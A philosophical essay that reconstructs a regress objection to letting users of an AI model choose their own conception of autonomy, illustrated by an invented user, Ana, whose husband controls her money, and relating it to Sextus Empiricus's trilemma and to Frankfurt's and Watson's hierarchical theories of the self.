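# The regress objection to letting users choose their own conception of autonomy

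## Three conceptions of autonomy and the proposal to let users choose

Autonomy means self-government, but philosophers disagree about what self-government requires, so an AI assistant told to respect its user's autonomy needs a particular account of it. One proposal is to let each user choose the account. The regress objection to this proposal concerns whether the user's choice can settle which account the assistant should use. No published paper appears to raise the objection against AI assistants in exactly this form. It is reconstructed from older debates about human self-government, which took their present shape in the 1970s.

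The disagreement over what autonomy means already matters in practice. According to *Safeguarding Autonomy* (2025), a paper on machine-learning decision systems, European regulations often use the concept although there is no agreement on its precise definition.

### The general idea and its conceptions

People govern themselves when they act on reasons and motives that they take as their own, and nobody has planted those motives in them or forced them to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides the usual requirements for autonomy into two groups. Competency conditions require that a person can think rationally and control herself, without systematic self-deception. Authenticity conditions concern her relation to her desires, and typically require that she can reflect on and endorse them.

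Autonomy in this sense is about whether a person's desires are her own, not whether she is free to act on them. A person can also be autonomous in some parts of her life but not in others. Philosophers would say that a smoker who cannot quit but runs the rest of her affairs well is autonomous as a person (globally) but not about cigarettes (locally).

Whether someone counts as autonomous matters because autonomy is a barrier to paternalism, which is interference with people for their own good. Lee (2022), in *Dialogical Answerability and Autonomy Ascription*, gives the example of doctors, who must respect a patient's decisions once they regard her as autonomous, however imprudent those decisions look from outside. An assistant often faces smaller versions of this problem. When a user asks for something that looks bad for her, the assistant can do it, question it or suggest something else,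 and which of these respects her depends at least partly on whether the request is self-governed.

People disagree about what makes a motive a person's own and how much control over her circumstances she needs to be autonomous. Philosophers separate the general idea of autonomy from particular conceptions of it, which are theories of what makes a choice or a life self-governed. The same distinction applies to fairness. Two heirs may agree that they should divide an estate fairly but disagree about how, because one thinks that fair shares are equal shares and the other thinks that whoever nursed their mother should get more. They share the idea of fairness but hold different conceptions of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's general entry on autonomy describes it as "essentially contested", meaning that argument over how to understand it is to be expected.

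### Procedural, substantive and relational

On a procedural conception, a choice is autonomous if the person reached it or endorsed it in the right way, whatever its content. Marilyn Friedman, for example, holds that a person is autonomous when she acts on wants she has endorsed on reflection, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*. This reflection need not be conscious or laborious, and it can partly consist of emotions. Friedman accepts that a woman who stays with an abusive husband because of religious or moral norms of marriage that she really cares about can be choosing autonomously. However, she thinks that coercive conditions make the woman's reflections a less reliable guide to what she cares about, and she ranks her below a woman who rejects such norms altogether. The procedural view is attractive because it distinguishes governing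 oneself from governing oneself well, so nobody can overrule a person's bad decisions in the name of her own autonomy. Procedural accounts are content-neutral in the sense that they place no limit on what a person may autonomously choose, though the term also has stronger senses. Most accounts of personal autonomy are content-neutral in this sense, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*.

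Substantive conceptions hold that autonomy requires not only a good procedure but also, depending on the version, certain values, attitudes to oneself such as self-respect, or an ability to recognise real reasons. Paul Benson's best-known case shows why someone might want such a requirement. An excitable, imaginative woman trusts her husband, a physician, who treats her temperament as a medical condition and her as unstable. His diagnosis fits the science of the day, so she has what seem to her good grounds for believing him, and she ends up disoriented and convinced of her own incompetence. She can still reflect critically, but Benson concludes that she lacks autonomy because she no longer regards herself as competent to answer for what she does. People are drawn to this view by the thought that someone who has absorbed a low opinion of herself can reflect on her choices for years without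 overcoming it.

Benson's condition is weakly substantive because it concerns how the woman sees herself and leaves open what she may choose. Strongly substantive theories restrict the choices directly. On Thomas Hill's view, choosing servility is a failure to respect oneself as a moral equal, and therefore a failure of autonomy. Susan Wolf's view, which requires the capacity to tell right from wrong, is harder to classify. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it among the strong theories, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's feminist entry places it outside them.

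Relational conceptions make autonomy depend partly on a person's social relations, such as whether somebody else dominates her. In *Personal Autonomy in Society* (2006), Marina Oshana argues that a person can control her motives without controlling her life. On her account, an autonomous person has actual power and authority over the choices that shape her life. A serf therefore lacks autonomy even if he is content with his lord. A prisoner has it on the day of his release, if he is otherwise competent, even if he would rather return to prison. The view is appealing because some losses of self-government are due to a person's circumstances and can't be reversed by changing her attitude.

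The relational family overlaps with the procedural and substantive ones. Friedman's theory is procedural, but she stresses that family and community can strengthen or stunt the capacity to reflect, so relations matter in her theory as causes. In other theories they are part of the definition of autonomy. Andrea Westlund holds that autonomous people are disposed to answer for their commitments when others challenge them, which brings other people into the definition without restricting what the commitments can be. Benson's condition is both substantive and relational, because it requires a person to see herself as able to answer to demands that others might fairly make of her. Oshana's test ignores the content of a person's preferences, so it is content-neutral in one sense, even though she argues against content-neutral theories. A designer who offers users "the relational conception" therefore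 has to decide which one. A view like Oshana's is the most distinctive candidate, because its verdict on whether a user is autonomous can stay the same whatever the user's psychology.

### Ana's instruction

Philosophers discussing these theories often return to Hill's example of the Deferential Wife. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, entertains his guests and moves to a new city for his job. She tends not to form her own interests, and when she does, she treats them as less important than his. She seems unconflicted about this. Philosophers who sense that something has gone wrong disagree about what it is.

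Ana is an invented user who thinks carefully about her life, and nobody has deceived or manipulated her into her views. But she thinks little of her own standing and assumes that when her wishes conflict with other people's, hers should give way. Her husband controls her money. She tells her AI assistant to run the household finances as he wishes and never to suggest alternatives. The assistant has instructions to respect her autonomy.

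An assistant that follows a procedural conception considers how Ana arrived at her instruction. It checks whether she understood it, whether she had considered other arrangements, and whether anyone was pressing her. Ana meets these conditions, so the assistant does as she says. It pays the bills in the order he likes and moves the savings where he wants them. If it notices that an arrangement leaves Ana with nothing in her own name, it does not mention this, because her considered instruction included a request for silence.

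An assistant using a substantive conception such as Benson's would look at why Ana gave the instruction and find her belief that her wishes hardly count. It may well keep paying the bills, but it would not accept the ban on alternatives at face value. It might ask what she would want if her say weighed as much as her husband's, or point out that she could keep some savings herself. A strongly substantive assistant would go further and fault the instruction for its content. On Benson's version, by contrast, the assistant should carry out the same instruction if it came from a woman with a firm sense of her own worth.

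A relational assistant of Oshana's kind focuses less on Ana's frame of mind than on who can move the money, whether she could refuse him, and what would happen to her if she did. Since she lacks power over something so central to her life, the assistant tries to get her some by telling her what the accounts hold and explaining how she might open one of her own. It would continue to do this after her self-esteem recovered. Oshana judges Hill's wife in the same way, holding that she lacks autonomy because her position is subservient and that her wanting to be in it is irrelevant.

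Changing the details of Ana's case changes which assistants agree. Suppose that Ana respects herself but her husband still controls the money. The assistant that follows Benson now complies, as the procedural one does, and only the relational assistant objects. Suppose instead that her self-regard stays low, but she has her own salary, equal control of the accounts and the power to withdraw her instruction at any time. The relational assistant now has little to object to, while the one that follows Benson still objects. The two assistants therefore disagree about what autonomy requires, and a closer reading of Ana's message would not resolve the disagreement.

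Judging whether Ana is autonomous does not by itself settle what an assistant should do. Some philosophers think it disrespectful to tell a competent woman who endorses her situation that she is not autonomous; others reply that the judgment alone implies no disrespect. An assistant could judge that Ana's instruction is not self-governed and follow it anyway, perhaps because refusing would expose her to her husband's anger. But it has little room to compromise on the last clause of her instruction, since it must either mention the savings account or leave it out.

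### Letting Ana pick

The proposal is to let Ana, rather than the assistant's maker, choose which conception of autonomy the assistant uses. The assistant describes the three conceptions in plain language and applies the one she picks. It might offer to follow whatever she has properly thought through, to speak up when she seems to be undervaluing herself, or to watch whether she has any real say in her own affairs. Assistants already accept standing instructions about things like tone, but Ana's conception choice is at a higher level because it governs how the assistant treats her later instructions. If she picks the procedural conception, her order about the finances stands, including the requirement to stay silent. If she picks the substantive one, the assistant has her permission to question that order, even when she would prefer that it didn't.

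Nobody seems to have published a design that works quite like this. The closest is *Design for Human Autonomy* (Pesch, van de Poel and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from TU Delft, which concludes that designers "cannot assume a singular conception of autonomy." People expect different amounts of control at work, behind the wheel and in a hospital bed, so a designer who settles on one conception may choose the wrong one. The paper also takes an example from Janna van Grunsven and Sabine Roeser: technology that helps disabled people live as much as possible like people without disabilities can impose somebody else's idea of independence on users who have worked out their own.

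The white paper only partly supports letting Ana choose. Its three conceptions are agency, freedom and responsibility, a different set from the three on Ana's menu. It also recommends negotiation among the people a system affects, in each setting where the system will operate. In Ana's house, those people include her husband, and the negotiated answer might simply be his. That is a reason to prefer a choice that belongs to the user alone.

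The best case for letting her choose begins with the disagreement among philosophers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's feminist entry on autonomy reports no consensus on which theory is correct, and each of the three has well-known problems. Critics of procedural theories cite a successful, well-liked student who spends heavily on her looks because she has absorbed the idea that appearance measures worth. Even if she endorses the idea on reflection, many philosophers hesitate to call it her own. Opponents of strongly substantive theories object that these confuse ruling oneself with choosing rightly, and Oshana's critics say that her view could be used to justify paternalism. Catriona Mackenzie has tried to reconcile the rival theories by treating them as accounts of different dimensions of autonomy. She may be right, but the assistant would still need some way to determine which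 dimension matters for Ana's instruction, since Ana does well on reflective skill and badly on opportunity. It doesn't help much that most accounts are procedural, because their popularity doesn't resolve the student case.

It is also unclear why a company should decide. Lee imagines Jane, a contented housewife who counts as non-autonomous under a theory by Natalie Stoljar because she does not filter oppressive gender norms out of her decisions. Jane protests that she really wants the life she has. Lee argues that overruling her without consulting her is disrespectful, because it denies her the authority to speak for herself, and careless, because outsiders easily get a stranger's motives wrong. Both points apply more strongly to a software company, which has never met its user and has a product to sell. *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (2026) reviews studies of assistive technology and describes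 users who similarly wanted the authority to set the terms of their support, as well as the ability to act on their own will. Those users were not choosing between philosophical theories, but it would be odd to let them set those terms without also letting them choose the standard by which an assistant judges their decisions.

Users also differ in what they value. IT:U's *Human autonomy and AI*, a news item from an Austrian university, quotes Philipp Wintersberger, who studies user interfaces, on assistants that make decisions for people. He expects someone who prizes calm to be happy with such a system, while someone who puts work first and needs immediate access will probably find it annoying. The philosophical literature has weightier examples. Uma Narayan describes the Sufi Pirzadi women of India, who live in relative seclusion and veil in public. They say openly that these practices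 restrict their education and movement, but they also value the standing and propriety they gain from them. A single built-in conception of autonomy would treat all these women alike, and would treat them the same as people who see the practices as confinement.

Lee's argument, however, supports less than the proposal needs. She wants others to ask Jane and take what she says seriously, but she grants that people can be wrong about their own autonomy and that a fluent answer can hide oppressive influence. The proposal lets Ana's answer set the standard, which gives it more authority than testimony for others to weigh. Once she has read the three descriptions and picked one, her choice is the justification for everything the assistant does with the household money and everything it keeps from her. It is unclear whether one choice can justify so much.

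## The objection, premise by premise

Suppose that Ana picks the procedural conception, and her sister later asks the company why its assistant never told Ana that she has no savings in her own name. The company can answer that Ana chose the conception under which her order of silence stands. The regress objection is an argument that this answer cannot be the end of the matter. It has five premises:

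1. The assistant applies a conception of autonomy to Ana because she chose it.
2. Her choice can settle which conception applies only if the choice was itself autonomous.
3. Whether the assistant should count her choice as autonomous depends on the judging conception, meaning whichever conception it uses to decide this.
4. Either Ana picks the judging conception in a further choice, or it is the conception she has just picked, or someone else has fixed it.
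5. If she picks it in a further choice, the same question arises about that choice. If it is the conception she has just picked, the assistant is relying on her choice to show that her choice counts. If someone else fixed it, that person made the decisive selection.

Therefore Ana's choice cannot be the final justification for applying the conception. The company is left with a regress, a circle or a conception selected by someone other than Ana.

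### Why someone might accept the premises

The word "because" matters in premise 1, since the proposal treats Ana's choice as what entitles the assistant to use one conception rather than another. The objection wouldn't apply to a company that offered the menu only because customers like settings. According to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), recent work on pluralistic alignment, which aims to build AI for people whose values differ, similarly lets stakeholders set their own targets instead of merging everyone's values into one.

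Cases where a choice goes wrong make premise 2 plausible. If Ana's husband had dictated her pick, or the assistant had mixed up the three descriptions, nobody would think that the pick had settled anything. The proposal appeals to people who care about self-government, and they have no reason to defer to a pick that wasn't self-governed. If anything, Ana's pick should have to meet a high standard, because it sets a higher-level rule. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), in a discussion of how a whole society might endorse the rules for its AI, suggests that people can delegate the rules for low-level goals, but that higher-level rules need stronger forms of endorsement.

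Premise 3 is about the assistant's verdict. If one conception of autonomy is true, then Ana's choice either was or wasn't autonomous, whatever anyone thinks about it. But the assistant needs a conception to find out which. Epistemologists call a similar difficulty the problem of the criterion, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* traces to antiquity. We seem to need a criterion of knowledge to tell which of our beliefs are knowledge, but we seem to need some examples of knowledge before we can find the right criterion. Likewise, the assistant needs a conception to tell which choices are autonomous, but under the proposal it gets that conception from a choice it must already know to be autonomous.

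Premise 4 looks exhaustive. The judging conception comes either from Ana or from someone else, and if it comes from Ana, it comes either from the pick in question or from another one. A longer loop, where Ana's procedural pick passes a relational test and her pick of the relational test passes a procedural one, is still a circle. Nor is there a gap if the judging conception is said to be simply the correct one, fixed by nobody. A person still has to decide that it is correct and build it in, and as long as philosophers disagree about autonomy, that decision is an outsider's selection.

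### Two rounds with Ana

Ana picks the procedural conception because she would find it presumptuous to have an assistant speak up for her. The assistant now has to decide whether this pick was autonomous. By a procedural standard it was, since she read the three descriptions, understood them and was under no pressure. By Benson's standard it is doubtful, because the same belief that her wishes hardly count seems to have led her to it. By Oshana's standard it probably was not, because Ana has so little power at home that she may not even be able to keep a setting her husband dislikes. The three standards therefore disagree about her pick, as they did about her instruction on the finances.

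The designer would rather not decide how the assistant should judge Ana's pick, so the assistant asks her to choose. She answers that a choice counts if she has thought it through, which is the procedural conception again. But she still has the same opinion of herself, and her husband still controls the accounts. Anyone who doubted her first answer for those reasons has the same reasons to doubt the second, and would have them again in a third round.

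It doesn't help if Ana answers differently. Suppose in the second round she picks the substantive conception, because the assistant's description of it sounded wise and she tends to trust other people's judgment over her own. Her original pick fails by this new standard, so the assistant can no longer apply the procedural conception on her authority. But she may have given the new answer out of the deference that Benson worries about. The assistant then has two conflicting answers from Ana and no reason to trust either.

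### When a regress does damage

Not every infinite regress is a problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* defines one as a series with a first member but no last, in which each member somehow leads to the next. The natural numbers form such a series, and few people find that objectionable. Philosophers call a regress vicious when it gives a reason to reject the theory that produces it. For example, there is reason to reject the claim that every event is caused by an earlier one, because there is good evidence that past time is finite.

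Ana's choices seem more like the events than the numbers, since she can't make infinitely many choices before the gas bill is due. This complaint is fairly shallow, though, because a defender of the proposal could say that Ana need not actually make the further choices, as long as she would make each one if the assistant asked.

A better complaint is about where Ana's picks get their authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the worry with sugar. Anne borrows a bag from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi. If the chain ends, Anne's sugar came from the last person, who is now a bag short. If it never ends, Anne has a bag of sugar but nobody is a bag short. Ana's picks are like the borrowers because each gets its authority from the next.

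Some philosophers see little problem with endless chains. Ricki Bliss argues that each member of such a chain has a good explanation in the next member. This does not explain why the whole chain has the feature in question, but whether that matters depends on what we wanted to know. Graham Priest imagines an endless line of objects, each of which becomes active only if its predecessor activates it. They could all be active without contradiction, but nothing in the line explains why they are all active rather than all passive.

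Priest's example fits Ana closely. Suppose that a pick has authority if and only if the next pick has authority and selects a conception that approves the earlier one. If Ana approves of her earlier picks at every round, then either all of them have authority or none do. Both possibilities are consistent with everything she has told the assistant, so her answers can't establish that her original pick has authority. But if she disapproves of even one pick, that pick and all the ones before it, including the original, lack authority, whatever she answers later.

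Bliss may be right that some chains don't need an overall explanation, but the proposal does need one, because Ana's sister is asking for it. She wants to know why the company should treat any of these picks as decisive when they all come from a woman who defers to her husband and depends on him for money.

Bob Hale distinguishes transmissive explanations, in which the next member of a series passes on a status it already has, from explanations in which that status plays no part. Peter Klein's defence of endless chains of reasons is of the second type. He thinks one belief can support another simply by making it more probable. The supporting belief needs its own reason, but its support for the other does not derive from that reason. Under premise 2, however, a later pick can support an earlier one only by being autonomous, so the explanation is transmissive and the regress is vicious. The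 designer could avoid this by treating Ana's repeated answers as evidence that her view is stable. But then the assistant would be relying on stability, and somebody must have decided that stability is what matters.

In Harry Frankfurt's theory of the self, a desire is a person's own if she has a higher-order desire that endorses it. This theory faces the same demand for something further behind each endorsement.

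### The ancient trilemma

The three outcomes in premise 5 have a long history. In *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, Sextus Empiricus, who probably lived in the second or third century CE (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Sextus Empiricus*, 2014), sets out five "modes", or patterns of argument, that he attributes to later sceptics. One mode begins from the endless disagreement among philosophers and ordinary people, much as the regress objection begins from disagreement about autonomy. Three others form a trilemma about justification. When someone offers a proof, the sceptic asks what supports it. Either the demand for support goes on for ever, or the person supports the proof with what it was meant to prove, or the person assumes something without argument, which Sextus Empiricus calls hypothesis.

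The regress applies to Ana's case almost unchanged. The circle does too, although philosophers are less sure than the ancient sceptics were that circular justification is always bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains William Alston's argument that nobody can justify relying on basic sources of belief, such as perception and memory, without using those same sources. If we can accept that, circularity alone may not disqualify a choice that is supported by the conception chosen. But someone who chose a rival conception could defend that choice in the same way.

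The parallel between hypothesis and an outsider's selection is looser. The sceptic objects to a hypothesis because nobody has argued for it. A starting conception is a judging conception that someone other than the user fixes before she chooses. A designer might have excellent arguments for one, but the selection would still not be Ana's. That makes this outcome less arbitrary than a bare assumption, but still awkward for a proposal meant to let Ana decide.

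One of the sceptic's arguments against hypothesis does apply here. Sextus Empiricus says that if assuming something can help to prove a conclusion, one might as well assume the conclusion itself. Similarly, if the designer may assume a conception of autonomy to judge Ana's pick, the designer could instead assume one to judge Ana's instructions and drop the menu. To resist this argument, the designer has to show that the starting conception commits her to less than a built-in conception would.

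However, the assistant cannot use the sceptic's remedy, which is to suspend judgment and find that tranquillity follows. If the assistant suspends judgment about Ana's pick and meanwhile leaves the savings account out of its messages, it is doing what the procedural conception would have it do anyway.

### Relatives in work on AI

Writers on AI have run into parts of this argument while discussing other proposals. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, examines plans to have an AI follow the combined ethical views of society. Designers have to decide whose views count, how to find out what those views are, and how to combine them. They can't leave these decisions to the process itself, because its results depend on how they set it up. Baum compares this to deciding who gets to vote on who gets to vote, as when men in the United States and elsewhere voted to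 extend the vote to women.

Ana's case is simpler in some ways, because there are no other people's views to combine with hers and, under the proposal, her view is the one that counts. But the designer still needs a rule for which of her clicks, remarks and second thoughts amount to her choice. Baum and Slavkovik (2025; a different Baum) reach a related conclusion in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*. They argue that designers who combine people's views still make deep moral commitments, but in a different place, often where they are harder to see.

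The closest published argument to the regress objection is probably in Spizzirri's *The Specification Trap* (2025). It responds to the proposal that an AI could handle conflicts between people's values by learning their preferences about how to resolve those conflicts. Spizzirri replies that these meta-preferences are also values and conflict in the same way, so the regress either ends in an arbitrary choice or never ends. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) contains a similar argument about statistics, that any procedure for deciding whether a modelling framework is adequate is itself a framework, so its adequacy has to be decided too.

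Neither of those arguments depends on a choice that justifies itself. A preference about how to trade liberty against equality doesn't have to pass a test of liberty before it counts. But Ana is choosing a standard for choices, so the standard applies to her choice of it. This makes it tempting to use the standard to justify that choice, which would be circular.

### The charge that the scheme is already procedural

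Critics of the proposal can also make a separate charge:

6. A scheme that honours any properly made conception choice already applies the procedural conception, so it is not neutral among the conceptions it offers.

The scheme treats Ana's choice of conception much as the procedural conception treats any other choice. The assistant checks that she understood the descriptions and that nobody was pressuring her, then honours her choice. Neither her low opinion of herself nor her husband's control of the money disqualifies her. If she chose the relational conception, the assistant would start paying attention to who can move the savings. But it would stop as soon as she reconsidered and changed her choice, even if she changed it because of her husband's power over her.

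A designer might reply that the scheme contains a procedure for choosing but no theory of autonomy. Spizzirri considers a similar reply from constructivists in ethics, who think that rational procedures produce moral truths and might suggest giving an AI the procedure instead of the values. But somebody has to specify the procedure, and constructivists disagree about what it produces. The designer likewise has to specify what makes a choice "properly made", which is also disputed. Benson, for example, would deny that someone who thinks herself incompetent to answer for her choices can make one properly, however long she reflects.

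The regress argument can succeed even when this charge fails. Suppose the company honours a user's choice of conception only if the user has real power over their own affairs. The scheme is then relational, so the charge of hidden proceduralism fails. But the regress argument still succeeds, because the company has picked the conception it uses to judge users' choices.

If some philosopher found a type of decision that counts as a person's own without needing anything further to make it so, and Ana's pick were one, the regress would end with Ana herself. But the scheme might still be procedural, because it would honour her decision whatever she thought of her own worth and whoever held the bank cards. Answering the regress objection may therefore leave the scheme open to the charge that it is procedural.

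### What would follow, and where to resist

If the argument is sound, Ana's pick can't be the final basis for everything else, but it doesn't follow that she should have no choice. Her pick could still be a good reason for treating her in a certain way, and she could learn something about her own situation from the menu. Being able to change her mind could also be valuable, although each new pick would need judging as much as the old one.

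The argument doesn't favour any of the three conceptions. A company that dropped the menu and built in the procedural conception could not cite the regress objection in support, because it would be openly making the outsider's selection itself. The argument also leaves open whether Ana's pick was autonomous. It may well have been, but the assistant can't establish this from her pick alone.

People who want to defend the proposal have several places to attack:

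| Reply | What it denies |
|---|---|
| Ana's pick is one reason among several | Premise 1: the assistant applies the conception because she chose it |
| Choices can bind without being autonomous | Premise 2: only an autonomous choice can settle the matter |
| All the conceptions agree about this choice | Premise 3: the verdict depends on the judging conception |
| Some decisions speak for a person with nothing behind them | Premise 5: a further choice always raises the same question |
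| A conception may confirm the choice that selected it | Premise 5: the circle is a defect |
| A starting conception can be neutral | Premise 5: whoever fixes it makes the decisive selection |
| Honouring a choice requires no theory of autonomy | Claim 6: the scheme is already procedural |

The attack on premise 3 resembles Roderick Chisholm's preferred response to the problem of the criterion. He thought every response begged the question, but starting from clear cases at least let epistemologists make progress. There are clear cases here too. If Ana's husband entered the pick while she was asleep, it wasn't autonomous on any conception. If a woman has a firm sense of her own worth, a salary and equal control of the accounts, and has thought about her pick, all three conceptions on the menu will probably approve it. The assistant can then count her pick as autonomous without deciding which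 conception is right. But the three conceptions would also have the assistant treat most of this woman's instructions the same way, so the reply works best for users whose pick makes the least difference, and Ana isn't one of them.

Premise 2 is open to a more general attack. When Ana chooses a dentist, the receptionist doesn't check whether the choice was autonomous before booking her in. Her choice binds because she will have to live with the result, and because anyone who overruled her would need a better claim to decide than she has. A software company would struggle to show that it has a better claim. If Ana's choice of conception binds for similar reasons, the argument fails at premise 2. But the assistant's instructions were to respect Ana's autonomy, and following a choice that binds for some other reason doesn't guarantee that the assistant is respecting it.

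## The regress and authority problems in hierarchical theories

Philosophers encountered the demand that each endorsement be backed by something further when they discussed Harry Frankfurt's 1971 article "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". Frankfurt asked what distinguishes persons from other creatures that have desires, and others have since used his answer as a theory of autonomy. Gary Watson reprinted the article in *Free Will* (1982) together with his own criticism of it.

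### Frankfurt's three addicts

A first-order desire is a desire to do something or not to do it. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a certain first-order desire. A person's will, in Frankfurt's terms, is the desire that actually moves her to act. If she wants a particular desire to be her will, she has what he calls a second-order volition.

Some second-order desires are not volitions. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and thinks he could help them more if he knew what the craving was like. The doctor wants to want the drug, but he doesn't want to take it, and he may even arrange things so that he can't. By contrast, a man has a second-order volition if he wants his desire to concentrate on his work to prevail over his other desires and move him to act. Unlike the doctor, he must already have the desire he wants to be moved by.

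Frankfurt then describes three addicts with the same physiological condition, none of whom can resist the drug. The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he has a second-order volition that the desire to abstain should move him. Because he has sided with the desire to abstain, it makes sense for him to say that he takes the drug against his will and that the force moving him is not his own.

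The wanton addict may have the same two conflicting desires, and he can plan cleverly to get the drug, but he has no volition about which desire should win. He does not care which desires move him, and Frankfurt thinks caring about this is essential to being a person. Frankfurt also counts animals and very young children as wantons.

The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore the craving if it faded. His will isn't free, because the craving would move him whether or not he wanted it to. Frankfurt still thinks the addict takes the drug freely, and may be responsible for taking it, because he has made the desire his own by wanting it to move him.

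*Desires and Beliefs* (2014) describes Frankfurt's account of what makes a desire a person's own as the most influential. On the corresponding account of autonomy, people act autonomously when they act on desires they endorse at a higher level. The unwilling addict's desire to abstain is therefore his own, but he fails to act on it.

Ana passes this test because she wants to defer to her husband about money and wants that desire to guide what she does. Frankfurt doesn't require her to have good reasons for this. He says that people can form second-order volitions capriciously, without thinking seriously about what is at stake, and that these volitions need not express a moral view.

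Gerald Dworkin's more demanding version, in *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981), requires people to reflect critically on their motives and identify with them. It also requires procedural independence in how they come to do so. Christman (1988), in his survey of the field, *Constructing the Inner Citadel*, quotes the formula that nothing may influence the identification in a way that makes it alien to the person. To apply this formula, we have to distinguish influences that subvert someone's critical faculties from those that improve them.

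Hypnosis presumably subverts a person's reflection, and a good education presumably doesn't. Ana is harder to place. Nobody has deceived her, but she may have learned as a girl that her wishes count for less than other people's, and it is debatable whether that lesson subverts her reflection or just supplies material for it. The formula may also get some cases wrong. In the master's thesis *Personal Autonomy*, Vice (1999) argues that some people meet both of Dworkin's conditions and still aren't autonomous.

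### Only more desires

Frankfurt saw that nothing in his theory limits people to two levels. Someone can want to have a second-order volition, want to want that, and so on. He thought only common sense and perhaps "a saving fatigue" keep people from refusing to side with any desire until they have formed another one about it. But he thought they can stop without being arbitrary. If the man who wants to be moved by his desire to work is decisively committed to it, there is no room to question whether he wants to want this. Frankfurt says the commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels.

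In "Free Agency" (1975), Watson objects to this by asking why a person can't be a wanton about his second-order desires. Suppose that an addict wants his desire to abstain to win, but also wants his craving to win, and doesn't care which of these second-order desires prevails. He is then in the wanton's position, one level up. Second-order volitions are themselves just desires, so adding them to a conflict increases the number of competing desires without giving any of them a special claim to be what the person really wants. The same thing can happen at every higher level.

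Watson doesn't think decisive commitment helps. If commitment just means refusing to go up another level, it is arbitrary. If it means more than that, then commitment is what makes a desire the person's own, and it no longer matters how high up the desire is. People might as well commit themselves directly to courses of action, and Watson thinks they usually do. They ask what is most worth doing, sometimes settle on an option they had no previous desire for, and only then want the corresponding desire to move them. In his own theory, a person's values have the authority that Frankfurt gave to her higher-order desires.

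This is relevant to the menu because Ana also starts from practical questions, about the gas bill and keeping the peace at home. The assistant asks her what makes a decision count as hers, which she may never have considered. Her answer will be at a higher level than her instructions, but by Watson's argument that alone doesn't give it more authority.

A higher-order desire could even be a worse guide to the person than the lower-order desire it is about. Christman reports an example of this from Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman's upbringing has conditioned her principles to fit an oppressive standard of behaviour. She hates washing the dishes but makes herself do it out of regard for her role. If higher-order attitudes represent the person, her dutifulness is her own and her irritation isn't, but Friedman thinks we may learn more about who she is from the irritation. Philosophers disagree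 about whether anyone has a "true" self, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but the example doesn't depend on there being one, because it only has to cast doubt on the assumption that the more reflective attitude is always the more authentic.

Thalberg (1978), in *Hierarchical Analyses of Unfree Action*, begins by asking what distinguishes desires that come from childhood conditioning, hypnosis or brainwashing from other desires. Christman reports that Thalberg thinks answering with procedural independence merely starts an infinite regress. A person's identification with a desire must itself be autonomous, so she has to identify with it at a higher level. That further identification must also be free of alien influence, which requires a fourth level, and so on. *Autonomy beyond Voluntarism* (2000) cites Thalberg and Watson for a different complaint, that the theory doesn't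 explain why higher-order attitudes should have authority.

### Regress, authority and origin

Critics of hierarchical theories tend to conflate three problems, each of which can arise without the others. The regress problem is that if an endorsement must itself be endorsed to count, every endorsement requires another, without end. The authority problem is to explain why a higher-order attitude should represent the person's own standpoint any more than the desire it evaluates. The origin problem, which Christman calls the ab initio problem, is that an endorsement, like a desire, may come from manipulation or oppression.

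A person can face the regress even when the authority and origin of her attitudes are beyond doubt. Suppose Bea has decided to give up meat. Nobody has manipulated her, and everyone agrees that her considered view represents her better than her appetite does. But she adopts a rule that no endorsement counts until she has endorsed it, and because she applies the rule to every endorsement she makes, she never reaches one that counts.

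Carl's case raises only the question of authority. He has loved painting for thirty years. One morning, on a whim nobody planted in him, he wants this love to stop motivating him. Suppose a single endorsement is enough, so there is no regress. The whim qualifies as a second-order volition, since Frankfurt allows people to form these capriciously. But it is hard to see why the whim, rather than his love of painting, should count as what Carl himself wants.

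On the origin problem, Watson mentions *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that conditions its citizens to want the lives it assigns them. The citizens may well have second-order volitions that govern what they do. Their desires agree at every level, so no higher desire has to overrule a lower one, and requiring further endorsements would only produce more agreement. The problem seems to be how they came to have these attitudes.

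Solving one problem often leaves the others in place. Hyun (1999) argues in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity* that appealing to higher-order desires can never guarantee that a choice is autonomous, because indoctrination can produce those desires too. Watson admits that his own theory, which identifies a person's standpoint with her values, has the same difficulty about origins as Frankfurt's. In Christman's example, a hypnotist tells someone to keep identifying with a desire even after she learns about the hypnosis. She would be fully committed to the desire, but the hypnosis would have produced that commitment.

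An attempt to solve the origin problem can also bring back the regress. The problem must have some limit, or no one would count as autonomous. Copp, in *Autonomy and the Social Construction of Values*, points out that children don't choose their values autonomously and that this doesn't undermine their autonomy, since without a society to shape them they might have had no values at all. *Autonomy beyond Voluntarism* attributes a related suggestion to David Zimmerman, that self-government can only develop out of something that isn't yet self-governed. A theory therefore has to distinguish a manipulator's influence from a parent's. One possible test is whether the person influenced would accept the influence if she reflected on it autonomously, but applying it requires knowing what makes that reflection autonomous.

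### Two kinds of reply, and a missing ingredient

Joel Anderson's *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) divides hierarchical theories by how they respond to the regress. Structural theorists, such as Frankfurt and Michael Bratman, rely on how a person's attitudes are arranged. Procedural theorists, including Dworkin, Christman and Alfred Mele, rely on how she came to have them. ("Procedural" is narrower here than on Ana's menu, where it would cover both groups as long as they place no limit on what a person may choose.) On a structural theory, the right arrangement needs no further endorsement, but a hypnotist could have produced it. Procedural theories can rule out the hypnotist by requiring the right history, but someone then has to say which histories are right.

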